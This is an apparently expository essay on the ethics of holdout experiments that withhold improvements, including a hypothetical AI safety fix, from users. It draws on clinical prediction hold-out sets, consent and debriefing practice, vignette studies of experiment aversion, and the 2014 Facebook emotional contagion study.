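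*Chapter 11 Experiments Ab Testing And Causal Evidence* in *Applied Business Analytics for Marketing Decision-Making*, a 2026 textbook chapter, lists uncertainty as the first of four conditions for a fair holdout, and describes withholding a known benefit as "a cost saving with a scientific alibi". Under the other three, the holdout should be no larger or longer than the statistics require. Its members should keep the existing experience, not a degraded one, with a rule for stopping if real damage appears. They should also receive the new version promptly if it wins.

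These rules work well for marketing offers, the chapter's subject, but they protect users less well against serious harm. Keeping users on the existing experience doesn't protect them if that experience is dangerous, and a company can't make up for an injury by supplying the fix later.

### Hold-out sets in clinical prediction

The closest well-developed debate about such holdouts concerns software that predicts illness. In Scotland, a model called SPARRA gives general practitioners a monthly estimate of how likely each patient is to need emergency admission to hospital within a year. Suppose a woman gets a high score, her doctor follows her up more closely, and she stays out of hospital. If the developers later retrain the model on her record, it will rate similar patients as low risk, and the next such patient will get less attention. To avoid this, some statisticians propose a hold-out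 set, a group of patients whose doctors receive no score, so that their records show what happens without one.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that a hold-out set "appears ethically tenuous", but argue that not using one will often be unethical. If developers never update a risk score, it goes out of date as the population changes. If they update it using data from patients it has already helped, it underestimates the risk to similar patients. Either way the score gets worse for everyone, whereas a hold-out set confines the loss to the people in it.

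They treat the size of the group as a cost to minimise. With N patients, of whom n are in the hold-out set, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score the developers trained on n held-out people. A bigger hold-out set means more people without a score but a better score for the rest, and under plausible assumptions there is a best size in between. The paper works this out for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method puts the best size at about 10,300 and another at about 13,300, or roughly 3% of the total. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, on their assumptions, the total cost grows at least in proportion to the population without a hold-out set, but only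 in proportion to N^(2/3) with a well-designed one.

Sums of this kind don't show who is made worse off. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) address that problem in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, using four principles of medical ethics. Beneficence, the duty to do good, gives reasons both for and against withholding a score. A doctor with access to an accurate score ought to use it for the patient in front of her, so withholding it fails that patient, but a health service responsible for all patients ought to keep the score accurate. Non-maleficence, the duty not to cause harm, also gives reasons on both sides. A held-out patient may miss care that she needed, and so may a patient whose outdated score is misleadingly low. Chislett and colleagues add that even a patient's consent does not give researchers unlimited permission to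 expose her to direct harm.

Held-out patients can still have any treatment they and their doctors agree on, but their autonomy is reduced because they lose information that might have affected the choice, and nobody asked whether they minded. A simple random draw is fair in that it doesn't systematically burden any group and produces data that represent everyone. Volunteers would differ from other patients, so a score trained on them might serve under-represented groups badly. Randomising whole hospitals or districts treats neighbours alike but makes care depend on where people live.

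Chislett and colleagues point out that equipoise can't justify withholding a risk score, because if the score improves care, there is no equipoise, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to use it. Their only argument for hold-out sets is that they keep the score from deteriorating. They conclude that every option violates some principle, so the choice has to depend on the risks. They think a hold-out set could be acceptable for SPARRA, which predicts emergency admissions in the next year, because such an admission is a distant event with many causes and the score is a small part of what a doctor considers. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a condition that can kill quickly. They say withholding those alerts would be a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent.

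An AI company can use the distinction between SPARRA and the sepsis model, but it can rarely use the argument for holding patients out of SPARRA. SPARRA deteriorates unless some patients go without it. The April fix keeps working even if everyone has it, so the holdout only helps the company learn about the fix.

One close parallel would be a system within the assistant that predicts which users are at risk of suicide and shows them a crisis line. If the crisis line works, retraining the system on what happened afterwards would teach it that those users were safe, as with SPARRA. But the people it flags are in immediate danger, like the sepsis patients, so Chislett and colleagues would be least willing to allow a hold-out set here. As an alternative, they say, developers could correct statistically for a score's effects if they had full records of how doctors responded to it and of the other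 relevant facts. Doctors' responses are hard for hospitals to record, but the company can log every crisis message its system shows. It would still be missing much about what happened to users afterwards, but it would need a hold-out set less than most hospitals do, and the medical argument relies on that need.

### Counting the cost of a delayed fix

How quickly can the justification for a holdout expire? Suppose a company keeps one million users on an old model that leads to serious harm in one user in 10,000 each month, which is 100 cases a month. A fix cuts the rate by 30%, so with the fix the same million people would suffer 70 cases. Each month of withholding therefore costs 30 extra cases, and six months cost 180. (All these numbers are invented.)

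After t months, the company expects 100t cases in the holdout, compared with 70t per million among users who have the fix, a difference of 30t. The standard error of a count of rare, independent events is about the square root of the expected count, here √(100t), or 10√t. The other 99 million users add almost no uncertainty, so the expected difference is about 3√t standard errors. A single check has an 80% chance of detecting the difference once it reaches 2.8 standard errors, which happens when t is about 0.87, or just under four weeks. By then the holdout has had about 26 extra cases. If it runs for six months anyway, about 154 more people are harmed because they lack the fix.

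The calculation assumes that the fix works from the first day, that harm follows quickly, that cases are independent, and that held-out users can't get the fix elsewhere. It also assumes that the company checks the data once, at a time it chose beforehand. A company that wants to stop as soon as possible will check repeatedly, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Applied Business Analytics for Marketing Decision-Making* puts the chance of a false alarm at roughly 22% over fourteen checks, compared with 5% for a single check. Repeated checks therefore need a stricter threshold. If the company waited until the expected difference was four standard errors, it would take about 1.8 months and 53 extra cases, still well short of six months.

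The assumption most likely to fail is that the company sees every harm, and a holdout becomes a worse way to measure a harm as the company sees less of it. If the company learns of only one case in ten, it sees 10 a month in the holdout, where it would expect 7 with the fix. Reaching 2.8 standard errors then takes ten times as long, nearly nine months. By then, withholding the fix has caused about 260 extra cases, most of which the company never hears about. A six-month holdout would cause 180 extra cases and might well end without a clear result.

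All of this assumes that the company has yet to discover the 30%. If it already had good evidence that the fix worked, as it did in April, the justification for withholding the fix was gone before the first day, and even the first 26 cases gave the company only a more exact figure. A more exact figure can prevent later harm only if some possible result would change what the company does.

A holdout can prevent more harm than it causes if its result could change the decision. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the fix backfires and raises the rate of harm by 30%, and that nobody would notice without a holdout. With 99 million people on the fix, that would mean 2,970 extra cases a month. If a holdout exposed the problem after one month and the company withdrew the fix, 14,850 cases would be prevented over the following five months. One month of data has about an 85% chance of exposing the problem,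 so the expected number of cases prevented is 1% × 85% × 14,850, or about 126. The expected harm is about 30 extra cases among the held-out users, because the fix very probably works.

On a simple count of cases, then, a one-month holdout is worth running even when the company is 99% sure of its fix. Clinical equipoise would forbid it, because it requires experts to be divided, and experts who are 99% sure are not. The debate about clinical hold-out sets involves the same conflict between minimizing total harm and respecting each person's claims, and no calculation settles it. But the count supports a holdout only while there is real doubt about the fix and the company is prepared to withdraw it. If the company would keep the fix whatever the data showed, the holdout prevents no harm and the 30 people are still harmed.

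## Whether users consent, and how people judge undisclosed experiments

Consent could settle part of this conflict. A user who knowingly accepted that she might go a month without a fix that probably works, so that the company could check for a rare fault, would have much less to complain about than a user who knew nothing. But companies that run A/B tests on social media don't ask users for consent and rarely tell them about the tests, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (2022). A company can still claim that users accepted its terms of service, agreed in advance to testing in general, can opt out, or will hear about the experiment afterwards.

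Knowing what informed consent normally includes helps in judging these substitutes. According to Sedenberg and Hoffmann (2016), in *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science and Internet Industry*, US policy first spelled this out in a 1971 guide from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Researchers had to explain the procedures and say which were experimental, describe the risks and expected benefits, and offer to answer questions. They also had to disclose any alternative that would be better for the person and tell her she could withdraw at any time. The duty to disclose alternatives matters most for the April fix, because the better alternative is the assistant that 99 million other people already have.

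### What the substitutes offer users

Meta relied on its terms of service instead of asking users for consent when it ran a series of large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides how to respond to accounts that appear to be bots collecting data, for example with a warning, a puzzle or a ban. The researchers, who all worked at Meta, randomly assigned accounts to different versions of the system. The reviewers who approved the research noted that every user had accepted the terms, which cover the use of data to investigate suspicious activity, and considered this transparent enough.

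Wilson and colleagues also say they had "proxy consent", because the platforms had agreed to the research. They compare this to a university giving permission for measurements on its campus network. But a proxy is supposed to protect the people it speaks for, and Meta was approving its own study.

An AI company's terms of service might mention testing, but a user who read them would not learn that she was in a holdout, how long it would last or what she was missing. Most users wouldn't even learn about the testing, because people rarely read terms of service, as Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) note in *Unexpected expectations*, a study of public reactions to Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. A user who objects can only stop using the product.

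In *Living Labs*, Schaer (2017) describes an experiment on SOFISwiki, a database of social science projects, that tested whether showing people statistics about their own projects made them contribute more. Beforehand, his team added a paragraph about online experiments to the terms of use and announced the new terms in a pop-up. The pop-up gave no details, and anyone who objected had to leave. Users went on as usual, and the support desk noticed no significant rise in questions. Schaer doesn't take this as agreement, and asks whether the team should have told people more and let them refuse. He admits that the team kept a low profile and mostly ignored such issues.

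Users who accept the terms don't thereby consent to going without the April fix, because they aren't told about the risk or the alternative. Even a careful reader would assume a clause about testing features meant new layouts or a different model, not an assistant that the company knows encourages self-harm.

Broad advance consent is better. When people sign up, the company could ask them separately whether it may sometimes keep them on an older version for up to six months to study long-term effects. They could refuse and still use the assistant. For an unproven improvement such as the March model, this consent may well be enough. Hallinan and colleagues think people may be more willing to accept a study that asks them to opt in, even if its design stays hidden.

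Consent is difficult because the facts change after people agree. A Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of a talk by Meyer suggests telling patients that nobody knows which of two options is better and asking whether they would help find out. A company could honestly say this about the March model on the day of its release, but not about the April fix. A user who agreed in January accepted uncertainty, but by April the company knows something she would want to know. It would have to tell her about the danger and the fix, then ask her again. Few people who understood that request would say yes, and even their consent would have the limits that Chislett and colleagues set for patients.

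Whether a right to opt out gives users a real choice depends on how the company announces it. Most people will never know about an option deep in a settings menu, but if the company writes to everyone before it randomly assigns users, they can refuse without giving up the assistant. Hallinan and colleagues think even this would have met some of the objections to Facebook's experiment. But an opt-out treats doing nothing as agreement, and people may do nothing for other reasons, such as not having read the message. It protects people least when a safety fix is missing, since a user in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to go looking for a research setting. To give her a meaningful choice in April, the company would have to tell her that the fix exists, and at that point it could give her the fix instead.

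Debriefing can give users the most information, including which group they were in and what they went without, but it comes too late for them to refuse to take part. In *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, a paper on experiments that use automated accounts, Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016) explain that psychologists allow deception if its benefits justify it and participants eventually learn the truth. Economists generally forbid deception, mainly because people who expect it may behave differently in later studies.

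Krafft and colleagues also cite surveys in which economists and participants judged leaving out information to be less bad than stating a falsehood. A holdout normally only leaves out information, but it involves a falsehood if the app displays "You have the latest version" to held-out users, or if a support agent tells them so when they ask.

A company could explain to a user in a July debriefing why its assistant encouraged her to hurt herself in May. She could then seek help or compensation, and a company that knows it will have to explain itself may be less willing to withhold a fix. But a debriefing doesn't make up for the missing consent, and it can't help a user who has died.

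### Children and paying customers

A child's click on "I agree" counts for less as consent than an adult's. Sedenberg and Hoffmann report that when Congress set up a national commission on research ethics in 1974, it asked the commission to work out separately what consent requires when the participants are children. Usually a parent gives permission, and the child also agrees if she is old enough. An AI company will struggle to do this because it often doesn't know which of its users are children or who their parents are.

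Parental permission also has limits. A father can reasonably agree to let his daughter wait until July for a better model, but not to let her keep using an assistant known to encourage self-harm. The company should therefore give a safety fix immediately to every account it has reason to think belongs to a minor, even though it will then learn less from its holdout about how the fix affects minors.

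Pupils who use an assistant at school have even less choice, because the school selected it and they can't leave. *Terracotta* (2023), a paper about a tool for classroom experiments, says the public has objected strongly when technologies enrolled their users in experiments unilaterally. The paper still defends classroom experiments, with an argument much like Meyer's about untested policies.

Paying customers have a claim that doesn't depend on research ethics. If the company advertises a subscription as access to its best model and gives some subscribers an older one at the same price, those subscribers haven't received what they paid for. The company could solve this by offering a discount to anyone willing to wait for new models. Accepting the discount would also be a good form of consent, since subscribers would know what they were giving up and what they were getting in return.

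Whether users pay makes no difference to the April fix. Free users face the same danger as paying users, and a refund doesn't compensate anyone for an injury.

### Would telling users spoil the result?

The main practical argument for secrecy is that an experiment stops working once people know about it. Wilson and colleagues couldn't predict which accounts their system would flag, so they would have had to ask every user on the platform for consent, or ask people at the moment the system acted. They say this would have been a large engineering task and would have risked biasing the results, because people might act differently if they knew they were in a security study, and those who agreed to take part might not resemble everyone else. They admit that nobody has rigorously tested either claim.

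Meta's situation differs from an AI company's in ways that weaken the argument for holdouts. The AI company chooses its million users in advance and can contact them at any time. Many of the people in Meta's experiments were also trying to defeat the system. A new warning that Wilson and colleagues introduced on Instagram reduced scraping, but some scrapers learned to get around it within about a month. Telling such people which defences are being tested could help them evade those defences. Almost no one kept on an old assistant has a reason to sabotage the study.

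Even at Meta, the argument doesn't apply to everyone in the experiments. Wilson and colleagues included only accounts that their classifiers flagged with high confidence, and reported that those classifiers were more than 90% precise. So up to one account in ten may have been innocent, and one Facebook test had more than a million accounts in each group.

An AI company has a good reason to conceal which group a user is in, because knowing could change how the user behaves. A user who learns that she has the old model may feel cheated, rate it lower and switch to a competitor, and the company will then be measuring her annoyance as well as the model. Researchers in drug trials avoid this problem by telling patients about the trial but not whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. An AI company could do the same, although some users will recognise the old model from its style or because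 it lacks features their friends have.

Concealing the experiment itself is harder to justify, because if both groups know about it, the effects of knowing mostly cancel out. In the invented case, the average loneliness score in July was 43 with the newer models and 42 in the holdout. If every user had known that the company was studying its long-term effects, and this had made them all report two points less loneliness, the averages would have been 41 and 40, still one point apart.

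Knowing about the study distorts the comparison only if it affects the two groups differently. That could happen if the new model invited people to confide in it and they held back because they knew about the study. The company can reduce this risk by announcing the holdout without saying that it is studying loneliness. This is one answer to Schaer's question about how much researchers can tell users without spoiling the experiment.

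Researchers can also measure how knowing about a study affects people's behavior. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (2025) describes an experiment on whether the threat of fact-checking makes state legislators more truthful. Some legislators received a letter warning them of the risks of being caught in a false statement, some received a letter saying only that a study of politicians' accuracy was under way, and the rest received no letter. Comparing the second group with the third shows the effect of knowing about the study. An AI company could similarly tell a random half of its users about a holdout and check whether the difference between the old and new models is the same for informed and uninformed users. It would have to leave the other half uninformed, which it could justify for the March model but not for the April fix.

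The argument for secrecy is weakest when the company knows the old assistant is dangerous. If users knew that it encouraged self-harm, many would use it more carefully or stop using it, which would spoil the measurement. But they would be doing so to protect themselves, and the company would be keeping them ignorant to prevent it.

The other worry, that volunteers differ from other users, is a reason not to ask people to opt in. A company can still tell all its users about a holdout, because informing everyone does not create a group of volunteers.

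A company can also correct for some of the differences between volunteers and other users. If it randomizes only people who agree to take part, the comparison is still fair, but the result applies only to people like them. Suppose the newer models make heavy users three points lonelier and everyone else half a point lonelier. If heavy users are 20% of all users, the average effect is one point. If they are 40% of the volunteers, the study's average will be 1.5 points. A company that knows how much each volunteer uses the assistant can give heavy users less weight and recover the one-point average, as long as heavy users who volunteer react like those who don't.

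How much volunteers differ from other people depends on who is asking and for what. *Online volunteer laboratories for human subjects research* (2019) found that online volunteers were not fully representative of the population, but not much less representative than the paid online participants many social scientists already use. Those volunteers had signed up for research, however, so a company can't infer from this whether its loneliest users would agree to be in a holdout.

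### Would users agree if asked?

A company might say that it doesn't need to ask users for consent because they would agree anyway. Researchers have tested a similar claim.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people, most of whom they recruited online. Each participant read a short story about somebody's decision and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, 413 participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections from catheters. One group read that the director had safety precautions printed on the back of doctors' badges, and another read that the director put them on posters. The rest read that the director ran an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster.

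On average, participants rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The experiment's rating was 0.94 standard deviations below that of the badges and 1.32 below that of the posters. Meyer and colleagues found smaller gaps outside medicine, where 2,270 people each read about one of seven other subjects, including genetic testing, self-driving cars and retirement plans. In every subject except basic income, people rated the experiment lower than the policies, by 0.44 standard deviations on average.

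Ignorance of science doesn't seem to explain the results. Education and scientific literacy explained almost none of the differences between participants, and health professionals at Geisinger, a large US health system, showed gaps of 0.86 and 0.87 standard deviations in two medical scenarios. A preference for one of the options doesn't fully explain the objections either, since the gap was 0.96 when a doctor chose between blood pressure drugs called only "drug A" and "drug B".

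Meyer and colleagues then changed the story so that chance decided the treatment in every version. Patients at a walk-in clinic saw whichever doctor was free, and each doctor always prescribed the same drug. The gap fell to 0.64. When they repeated the study with a different online sample, the gap was 0.15, just short of statistical significance.

In four experiments, Meyer and colleagues sorted the reasons participants gave for their ratings. None of the stories mentioned consent, but 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or notified the people in it, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy. Some participants also read that the purpose of the test was to later give everyone whichever option worked better, but their ratings were almost the same as those of people who hadn't read this.

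In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) reached the opposite conclusion after six studies of how people judge corporate experiments. Participants rated either changes in a company's policy or experiments testing those changes. When all the changes were rated acceptable, so was the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When one change was rated unacceptable, the experiment was too, but less so than the change itself. Mislavsky and colleagues conclude that people judge an experiment by the least acceptable policy in it.

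### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the experiment with. For example, two people might rate policies A and B. One gives A five points and B three, and the other does the reverse, so each policy averages four. If both people give an experiment comparing A and B the same score as the policy they like less, it gets three, one point below either policy's average. The experiment looks unpopular even though neither person minds experiments.

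Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that this explains most of Meyer and colleagues' results. The retirement scenario fits their account well. About 19% of participants objected to each policy and 37% to the test, roughly what one would expect if different people objected to each policy and all of them also objected to the test.

Meyer and colleagues' participants had each rated only one policy, so their data couldn't show which policy a given person liked less. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore paired ratings of A with ratings of B as if they came from the same people, matching the pairs to a correlation of 0.33 that they had measured among 99 new participants. Across the seven non-medical scenarios, the less-liked policy averaged 3.44 and the experiment averaged 3.48, so the aversion disappeared. Meyer and colleagues denied that their analysis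 had a problem or that the pairing fixed one.

Dietvorst and colleagues have a different objection to the hospital and drug stories. The experimental version of each story adds details, and participants may have disliked those details rather than the random assignment. In the hospital experiment, the director identifies two measures that might save lives but gives each patient just one, without saying why. In the drug experiment, the doctor is unsure which drug to prescribe and may be running a medical trial without oversight.

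*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) addressed the statistical objection by having each participant rate both policies and the test. The five studies included 1,955 people in total. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, and a positive number means people rated the test lower.

| Scenario | Participants | Gap from the average of both policies | Gap from each person's less-liked policy | Ranked the test best | Ranked the test worst |
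|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 301 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 37% | 46% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 301 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 451 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 448 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 454 | 0.15 | −0.25 | 42% | 31% |

Comparing the test with each person's less-liked policy shrinks the gap in every scenario, so Dietvorst and colleagues were right that the choice of comparison matters. But four of the five gaps remain, including those for retirement plans and genetic testing, which are separate from the disputed hospital and drug stories. Across the five studies, 24% of participants called the test inappropriate while objecting to neither policy. Some people do seem to dislike experiments as such, though the stories may still differ in other ways that affect the ratings.

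Later work has not settled how general experiment aversion is. Mazar and colleagues repeated the original research, then ran six altered versions of it, and concluded that the aversion was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the unaltered repetition reproduced the effect perfectly. They question what the altered versions prove, because those versions changed the scenarios in several ways, for example by asking people to judge several hospitals. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* (2025), an article on policy trials by Norwegian government agencies, still describes the question as open, citing survey evidence of a general aversion to randomisation but noting that others doubt whether the findings carry over to new settings.

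These studies don't establish whether a company's users would agree to a holdout. In Meyer and colleagues' seven non-medical scenarios, between 17% and 37% of participants called the test inappropriate. If held-out users felt the same way, between 170,000 and 370,000 of the hypothetical million would object. But 37% of Heck and colleagues' participants ranked the test as the best of the three options. Because opinion is divided, a company can't treat some users' approval of experiments as consent from the rest.

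### What people said about Facebook's experiment

Vignette studies measure reactions to invented cases, but Hallinan and colleagues studied reactions to a real one, the 2014 study in which researchers altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's Facebook feeds. They analysed 2,790 comments on 20 news articles, which let them include people who would never volunteer for a study or use Facebook.

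They found that people disagreed about what Facebook was, and therefore about what it had done wrong. Some had no idea that Facebook ran experiments, and they compared its users to lab rats. Others were more upset to learn that an algorithm selected what they saw, and worried about how a gloomier feed might affect someone already depressed. Many weren't surprised. Some of them scorned anyone who had trusted Facebook, and others pointed out that companies run A/B tests all the time.

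These reactions offer support for both sides of the vignette dispute. Many commenters disliked the idea of any experiment on Facebook, as Meyer and colleagues would expect. But the group with the more negative feed drew far more attention than the others, and Hallinan and colleagues cite a survey that found more support for a version of the study that only added positive posts. Both fit Mislavsky and colleagues' view that people judge an experiment by its worst condition.

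Commenters on the Facebook study seldom considered its benefits, even when they defended science. Explaining the value of a holdout may therefore not persuade users to accept it. Facebook users also had no way to find out whether they had been in the study, and the secrecy led some to wonder what else the company was testing.

Hallinan and colleagues looked for patterns in the comments and didn't estimate how common each view was. The articles all came from US and British publishers, and people who comment on news sites are not typical of the public. They also cite a *Guardian* reader poll in which 84% said they had lost trust in Facebook and 66% said they were considering closing their accounts. Readers chose whether to answer, so they may not be typical of the public either, and those who considered closing their accounts may not have done so.

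None of these studies measured how people react when a company knowingly keeps a safety fix from them. Meyer and colleagues chose pairs of policies that people found acceptable, and the Facebook commenters were reacting to an altered feed rather than a missing protection. But both sides of the dispute would probably predict that people will object to withholding the April fix. If people judge an experiment by its worst condition, they will judge this holdout largely by the prospect of leaving everyone with an assistant that encourages self-harm. If they also dislike experiments as such, they will think even less of it. The two sides differ over whether people would accept the March model's holdout or resent it simply because it was an experiment.

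An AI company could find out by describing both holdouts to a random sample of its users. It would have to ask them separately whether the company may run each holdout and whether they would be willing to join it, because people may approve of a study that they wouldn't join.

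## The 2014 Facebook emotional contagion study and its lessons

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that people see when they open the site, to find out whether the emotions in those posts would affect the people reading them. It did not ask its users about the study beforehand. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, wrote up the results with Jeffrey Hancock, a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory, who was Hancock's graduate student when the study ran. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published their paper in June 2014.

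### What Facebook did and found

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments on a total of 689,003 Facebook users. One made posts with positive words less likely to appear in users' feeds, and the other did the same for posts with negative words. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and used a second list to identify negative posts. Each time a user loaded their feed, Facebook omitted each post of the relevant kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. The user could still see an omitted post on the friend's own page, and it could appear the next time they loaded their feed.

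About 47% of posts contained positive words and only 22% contained negative ones, so removing positive posts shortened the feed much more than removing negative ones. To separate the effect of a shorter feed from that of a gloomier one, Facebook gave each experiment its own control group and removed a similar share of posts at random from those users' feeds, so nobody in the study saw an ordinary feed. At the 90% setting, users in the positive experiment and their counterparts in the control group lost about 42% of all posts on each viewing (90% of 46.8%). Kramer later described the change as affecting "a small percentage of content", which fits the 10% setting much better.

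Kramer and colleagues then counted more than 122 million words in users' own posts from that week. The table shows the difference between each group and its control group in the share of words that were positive or negative.

| Posts Facebook made less likely to appear | Words counted in users' own posts | Change (percentage points) | Size of change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.10 | 0.02 |
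| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | about 0.01 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 0.008 |

These effects were tiny. When Facebook showed people fewer of their friends' positive posts, they used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote that week. They also wrote 3.3% less overall, compared with 0.3% less when Facebook showed people fewer negative posts.

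The paper gives the second effect as 0.001 standard deviations, which appears to be a misprint. With two equal groups and N people in total, an effect in standard deviations is roughly 2t/√N, where t is the difference divided by its standard error. Here t is 2.71 and N is about 310,000, so the effect is about 0.01. The same formula reproduces the paper's other three effect sizes. The p-value in the last row also seems to be wrong, since the paper gives it as below 0.003 but the reported t of 2.19 implies about 0.03. The two results about the opposite emotion are therefore weaker than the other two, and the last one barely meets the usual threshold for significance.

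### Whether word counts measure mood

Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions on Facebook influence our own moods, but they measured only the words people posted. Their program counted words without analyzing sentences, so it would count "not a good day" as positive. John Grohol, a psychologist quoted in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, thought the researchers had put too much faith in the tool without discussing its limitations. Such errors probably don't explain the result, because they affect both groups and are therefore more likely to obscure a real difference than to create a false one.

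The difference is harder to interpret. People may have felt worse after reading gloomier feeds, or they may have felt the same and become more willing to complain because their friends were complaining. Kramer and colleagues rejected simple copying as a full explanation because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. But that result is the weakest in the table, and people may also feel freer to be cheerful when nobody around them is miserable. Kramer and colleagues point out that these word counts correlate with self-reported wellbeing, but the correlation doesn't establish whether a shift of a tenth of a percentage point reflects any change in how people felt.

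The analysis also leaves out anyone who wrote nothing. Judging from the paper's figures, about 68,000 of the 689,003 participants posted no status update that week, and any user who became too unhappy to post would be among them. The study therefore can't show that nobody was badly affected, and an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations isn't evidence of that either. An AI company would have the same problem if it tried to find out whether its assistant made users lonelier by searching their messages for words associated with loneliness instead of asking them.

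### What users had agreed to

Kramer and colleagues wrote that all users accept Facebook's Data Use Policy before creating an account, and that this constituted informed consent. In the policy that applied in January 2012, when the experiment took place, Facebook told users that it used their information to provide its services, and gave examples such as keeping the site safe and measuring whether advertisements worked. It did not mention research. A *Forbes* commentary republished in the Benton Institute's *Facebook Added 'Research' To User Agreement 4 Months After Emotion Manipulation Study* pointed out that Facebook added the word "research" in May 2012, in a line about "internal operations".

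*Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014) reports Facebook's reply that it had always asked permission to use people's information to improve its services, whether or not its policy used the word "research". This is a fair reply if the only complaint is the missing word. The University of Maryland Francis King Carey School of Law (2014) made a more serious complaint in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Both versions of the policy covered what Facebook could do with the information it collected. Facebook did not use either version to tell users that it might change what they saw in order to study their reactions, describe the study or its risks, or give people a way to decline. Users would not have given informed consent to the experiment even if Facebook had added "research" a year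 earlier.

### How the study got past review

As far as the public record shows, no ethics review board examined the experiment before it began. A former member of Facebook's data science team, quoted in the University of Maryland letter, said there was no internal review board at the time and the team could run almost any test as long as it didn't annoy users.

Cornell's review board became involved only after Facebook had run the experiment. It decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only the results, so he was not "directly engaged" in research on people. According to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*, Meyer agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell to review it.

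The claim that Facebook acted independently is questionable. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), which collects the statements of everyone involved, quotes the paper's note that all three authors designed the research. Cornell acknowledged only that Hancock and Guillory had taken part in "initial discussions", analysed results and helped write the paper. According to the letter from Maryland, the board's reasoning was untenable because it would let any university researcher avoid review by designing a study and having a company carry it out. In the letter's example, the Stanford Prison Experiment, a notorious 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners, would have passed if Facebook had run it at its headquarters.

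PNAS required authors to have their review board's approval and to confirm that participants had given informed consent. Susan Fiske, the editor who handled the paper, told a reporter that the authors had indicated Cornell's board had approved the study, and that she didn't think the journal should second-guess the board. But the board had decided the study did not need its review, so it had neither reviewed nor approved it.

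In July 2014 PNAS attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that editors have doubts about an article but are not withdrawing it. Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, wrote as editor-in-chief that consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases under the Common Rule, which PNAS follows as policy. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the rule when it collected the data, and the rule did not stop the authors from using them. Verma defended the decision to publish, based on the information the editors had been given, but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out.

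### Critics and defenders

Critics saw the study as research on human beings without their consent. In a letter to the FTC, critics at the University of Maryland argued that hiding research from users can be a deceptive trade practice, because a reasonable person would want to know about it before deciding whether to use a service. They also noted that Facebook had acknowledged the participants may have included minors. They asked the FTC to make Facebook obtain real consent, or debrief people afterwards if asking first would ruin the study, and to require review by a group independent of Facebook's management.

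Meyer and more than 30 other ethicists replied in *Nature* that the outrage was misplaced. Gizmodo's *Bioethicists Defend Facebook's Controversial Mood Study* quotes their argument at length. If Facebook messed with people's minds, they wrote, it was "no more so than usual", since it changes its ranking formula all the time. They added that no one knew in advance that the change would increase the risk to users, because some earlier studies had suggested that friends' good news makes people unhappy. In that case, the users who saw fewer positive posts would have been better off. They also suggested that people might merely have felt permitted to complain, rather than felt worse, and wanted Facebook and academics to run more studies to find out. They feared that the reaction would cause companies to do such research "in secret or not at all".

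The point about risk is close to an argument from equipoise, because before the study informed people could disagree about whether seeing fewer positive posts or fewer negative posts would make users feel worse. The argument's weakness is that one group was likely to feel worse on either theory, and Facebook was removing posts by emotion to find out which. Like Meyer's argument about A/B tests, it works only if either feed would have been acceptable for everyone, and the critics denied that either was acceptable without consent.

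The signatories disagreed about why consent was unnecessary. Symons, in *Bioethicists defend 'manipulative' Facebook study*, quotes their explanation that some thought the study fell within what users could reasonably expect of Facebook. Others thought it added little or no risk and that asking for consent might have biased the results, grounds on which US rules allow a board to waive consent. The signatories didn't consider the study an outrage, but they conceded that the researchers should have sought ethical review and debriefed the participants. One of them, Eric Meslin, said in the IU McKinney School of Law's *Hall Center Faculty Sign on to Defense of Facebook Study* (2014) that users also needed better disclosure at the start.

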